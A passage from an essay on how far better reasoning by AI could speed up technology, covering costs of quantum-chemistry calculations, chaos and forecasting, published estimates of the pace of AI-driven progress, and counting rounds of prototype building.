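Chemists therefore use approximations. The one they usually trust most for ordinary molecules is coupled cluster, whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size. If ten atoms take an hour, a hundred similar atoms take ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years. A computer a million times as powerful could handle a molecule only about seven times as large in the same time. Density functional theory is much faster, with computing time that grows roughly with the cube of the size, but it is less accurate.

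Small errors matter because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the molecules must cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E/kT)

At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts (eV) in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold. Errors of 0.1 to 0.2 eV are common with the method that needs less computation, and they make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 50 to 2,400. A calculation may therefore be good enough to reject most candidate catalysts but not to choose the best one.

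Better thinking can still greatly reduce the computation needed. Chemists have already found shortcuts that make accurate calculations practical for many large molecules, using the fact that distant electrons barely affect each other. Quantum computers could store the arrangements of electrons far more compactly, though they wouldn't solve every such problem quickly. The hardest cases are materials in which many electrons strongly influence one another, such as high-temperature superconductors.

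Simulating motion also has a serial bottleneck. A program that simulates a protein typically advances its atoms by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, and each step depends on the one before, so adding processors helps little. Motion that takes one second in a test tube takes 10¹⁵ steps to simulate. At a million steps a second, which is about as fast as specialised computers go, the simulation would take 32 years. AlphaFold avoided the problem by learning from structures that laboratories had already measured.

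### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a pinball table, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The fivefold growth of errors in pinball follows from a calculation in AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, by Jeffrey Heninger. The steps are:

1. The ball approaches a round disk of radius R, slightly off its expected path by a distance d.
2. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R.
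3. This changes the direction of the rebound by twice that angle.
4. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2Ld/R.

With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5. Predicting one more bounce requires a starting measurement five times as precise, and predicting five more requires one 3,125 times as precise. For chaotic systems in general, if errors grow as e^(λt), a forecast stays useful for roughly

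time = (1/λ) × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Better instruments extend a forecast only slightly, because its useful length grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, ten more days of useful forecast require measurements 32 times as accurate. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help even less, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

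Another essay, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, concludes that chaos puts provable limits on some abilities. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to using such limits to dismiss superintelligence altogether. If chaos made useful planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. That objection is right, and the AI Impacts essay's example of pinball supports it. Professional players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it.

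Engineers, too, often need only an average, such as the drag on a wing, rather than the path of each swirl of air. They can also measure and correct as they go. If a machine could nudge the pinball after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold before each correction, instead of growing fivefold twelve times in a row. The F-16 fighter is unstable at low speeds, and its computers keep it steady by adjusting the controls many times a second.

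| Problem | What limits calculation | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket's path to the Moon | very little | small corrections on the way |
| Drag on a new aircraft | turbulence | averages and wind tunnels |
| A new catalyst | small errors in energy | testing many candidates at once |
| A better superconductor | electrons that strongly affect one another | making samples; perhaps quantum computers |
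| A drug's effects over 20 years | incomplete knowledge of the body | early warning signs, if they prove reliable |
| Weather two months ahead | chaos | designs that tolerate any likely weather |

The drug is the hardest of these to design around. Nobody has a complete model of the body to simulate, and a researcher can't know whether an early sign predicts an effect 20 years later until someone has compared the two.

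### Four estimates of the pace

Anyone estimating how fast AI could advance technology has to decide how much of this waiting would remain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, frames the question in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps when other things are in short supply. Similarly, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

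Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can direct laboratory work, and expects it to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill matters more than luck. He also thinks people could have made many of them years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but did not turn into a gene-editing tool until about 25 years later.

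The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. In 2005, researchers worked out that it was a defence system when they noticed that parts of it matched viral DNA. Far fewer viral sequences were available for comparison in 1987. Others then had to show by experiment that it protected bacteria and find out which molecules did the cutting. Better thinking would probably have saved years, but not all 25.

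Amodei is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are compatible because Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects can run in parallel. Amodei expects an unavoidable delay while researchers build equipment and repeat experiments, possibly followed by enormous parallel progress. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks.

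Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers technology in general and concludes that a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is more likely than not. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. Progress ten times as fast therefore needs much more than ten times the effort. By the paper's model, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade.
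2. The paper rounds this up to 1,000, then multiplies by another ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which makes 10,000.
3. Once AI systems match human researchers, their total effort would grow at least fivefold a year in the cautious scenario, or about ten million-fold in a decade. This is 1,000 times more than necessary.

The weak point is the extra factor of ten, which rests on the assumption that more thinking can always replace experiments. If some steps have a fixed length, Amdahl's law limits the total speedup, however much thinking is added. For a project to go ten times as fast, the steps that thought can't shorten must take up no more than a tenth of its present duration.

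Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress, and millions of years' worth of thought could go into choosing the best experiments. The point about averages is fair for forecasting technology as a whole, but it is little help in forecasting a particular machine, because a self-copying factory is not finished until the essential part that takes longest to develop works.

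A later paper, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), argues that AI systems would first improve AI software inside a data centre until they could learn new tasks from as few examples as a person needs. Companies could then collect those examples quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. The paper guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

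It also predicts some delays. AI systems would have to create training material better than any human expert's, and would have no textbooks about methods they had just invented. But these problems would slow every stage by a similar proportion. If successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months, a 50% delay would lengthen them to 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and each would still take less time than the one before.

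Records of past experience can reasonably replace new experiments for jobs that people already do. But we can't use them to estimate how long an unprecedented machine would take to develop, because nobody has yet operated one. The necessary data would have to come from experiments.

The slowest of these estimates comes from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method from turning it into products and spreading their use, and expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that on this view research also learns from use in the real world, so a laboratory can't advance quickly on its own. A guide to the pair's position in their newsletter, Normal Tech, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so the systems can't remove them by improving their own design.

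Electricity is a good precedent for the slow spread of a new technology. American cities had power stations in the early 1880s, but factories gained little until about the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around many small motors. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits. A system that relies on thousands of firms to change their habits may wait decades to build what it designs, but one that already controls a few laboratories and workshops could build a prototype without waiting for wider adoption.

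| Source | What it covers | Pace | What it assumes about experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | biology and medicine | about 10 times faster | some delay remains, but much work can run in parallel |
| Forethought (2025) | technology on average | at least 10 times faster | ten times more thinking makes up for them |
| Forethought (2026) | learning existing jobs | most work within a year in competitive industries | recordings of human work supply most of the data |
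| Narayanan and Kapoor | effects on society | decades | learning from real use stays slow |

### Counting the rounds

Much of the disagreement about a single machine is over how many rounds of building and testing it needs and how long each round takes. Suppose a new kind of factory needs 20 rounds of prototypes and each round takes three months. Even if the thinking takes no time, the work takes five years. If better reasoning halves the number of rounds, it takes two and a half years. If better apparatus also cuts each round to two weeks, it takes 20 weeks.

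These numbers vary enormously between projects. James Dyson built 5,127 prototypes of his bagless vacuum cleaner in about five years, or nearly three a day. A designer who could calculate the airflow well might have skipped most of them. A trial of whether a drug slows ageing may need only two or three rounds, but each could last a decade, so cutting one would save years without shortening the others. Engineers could count the rounds in past projects from their records, but finding out how many a better thinker could have skipped would be much harder.
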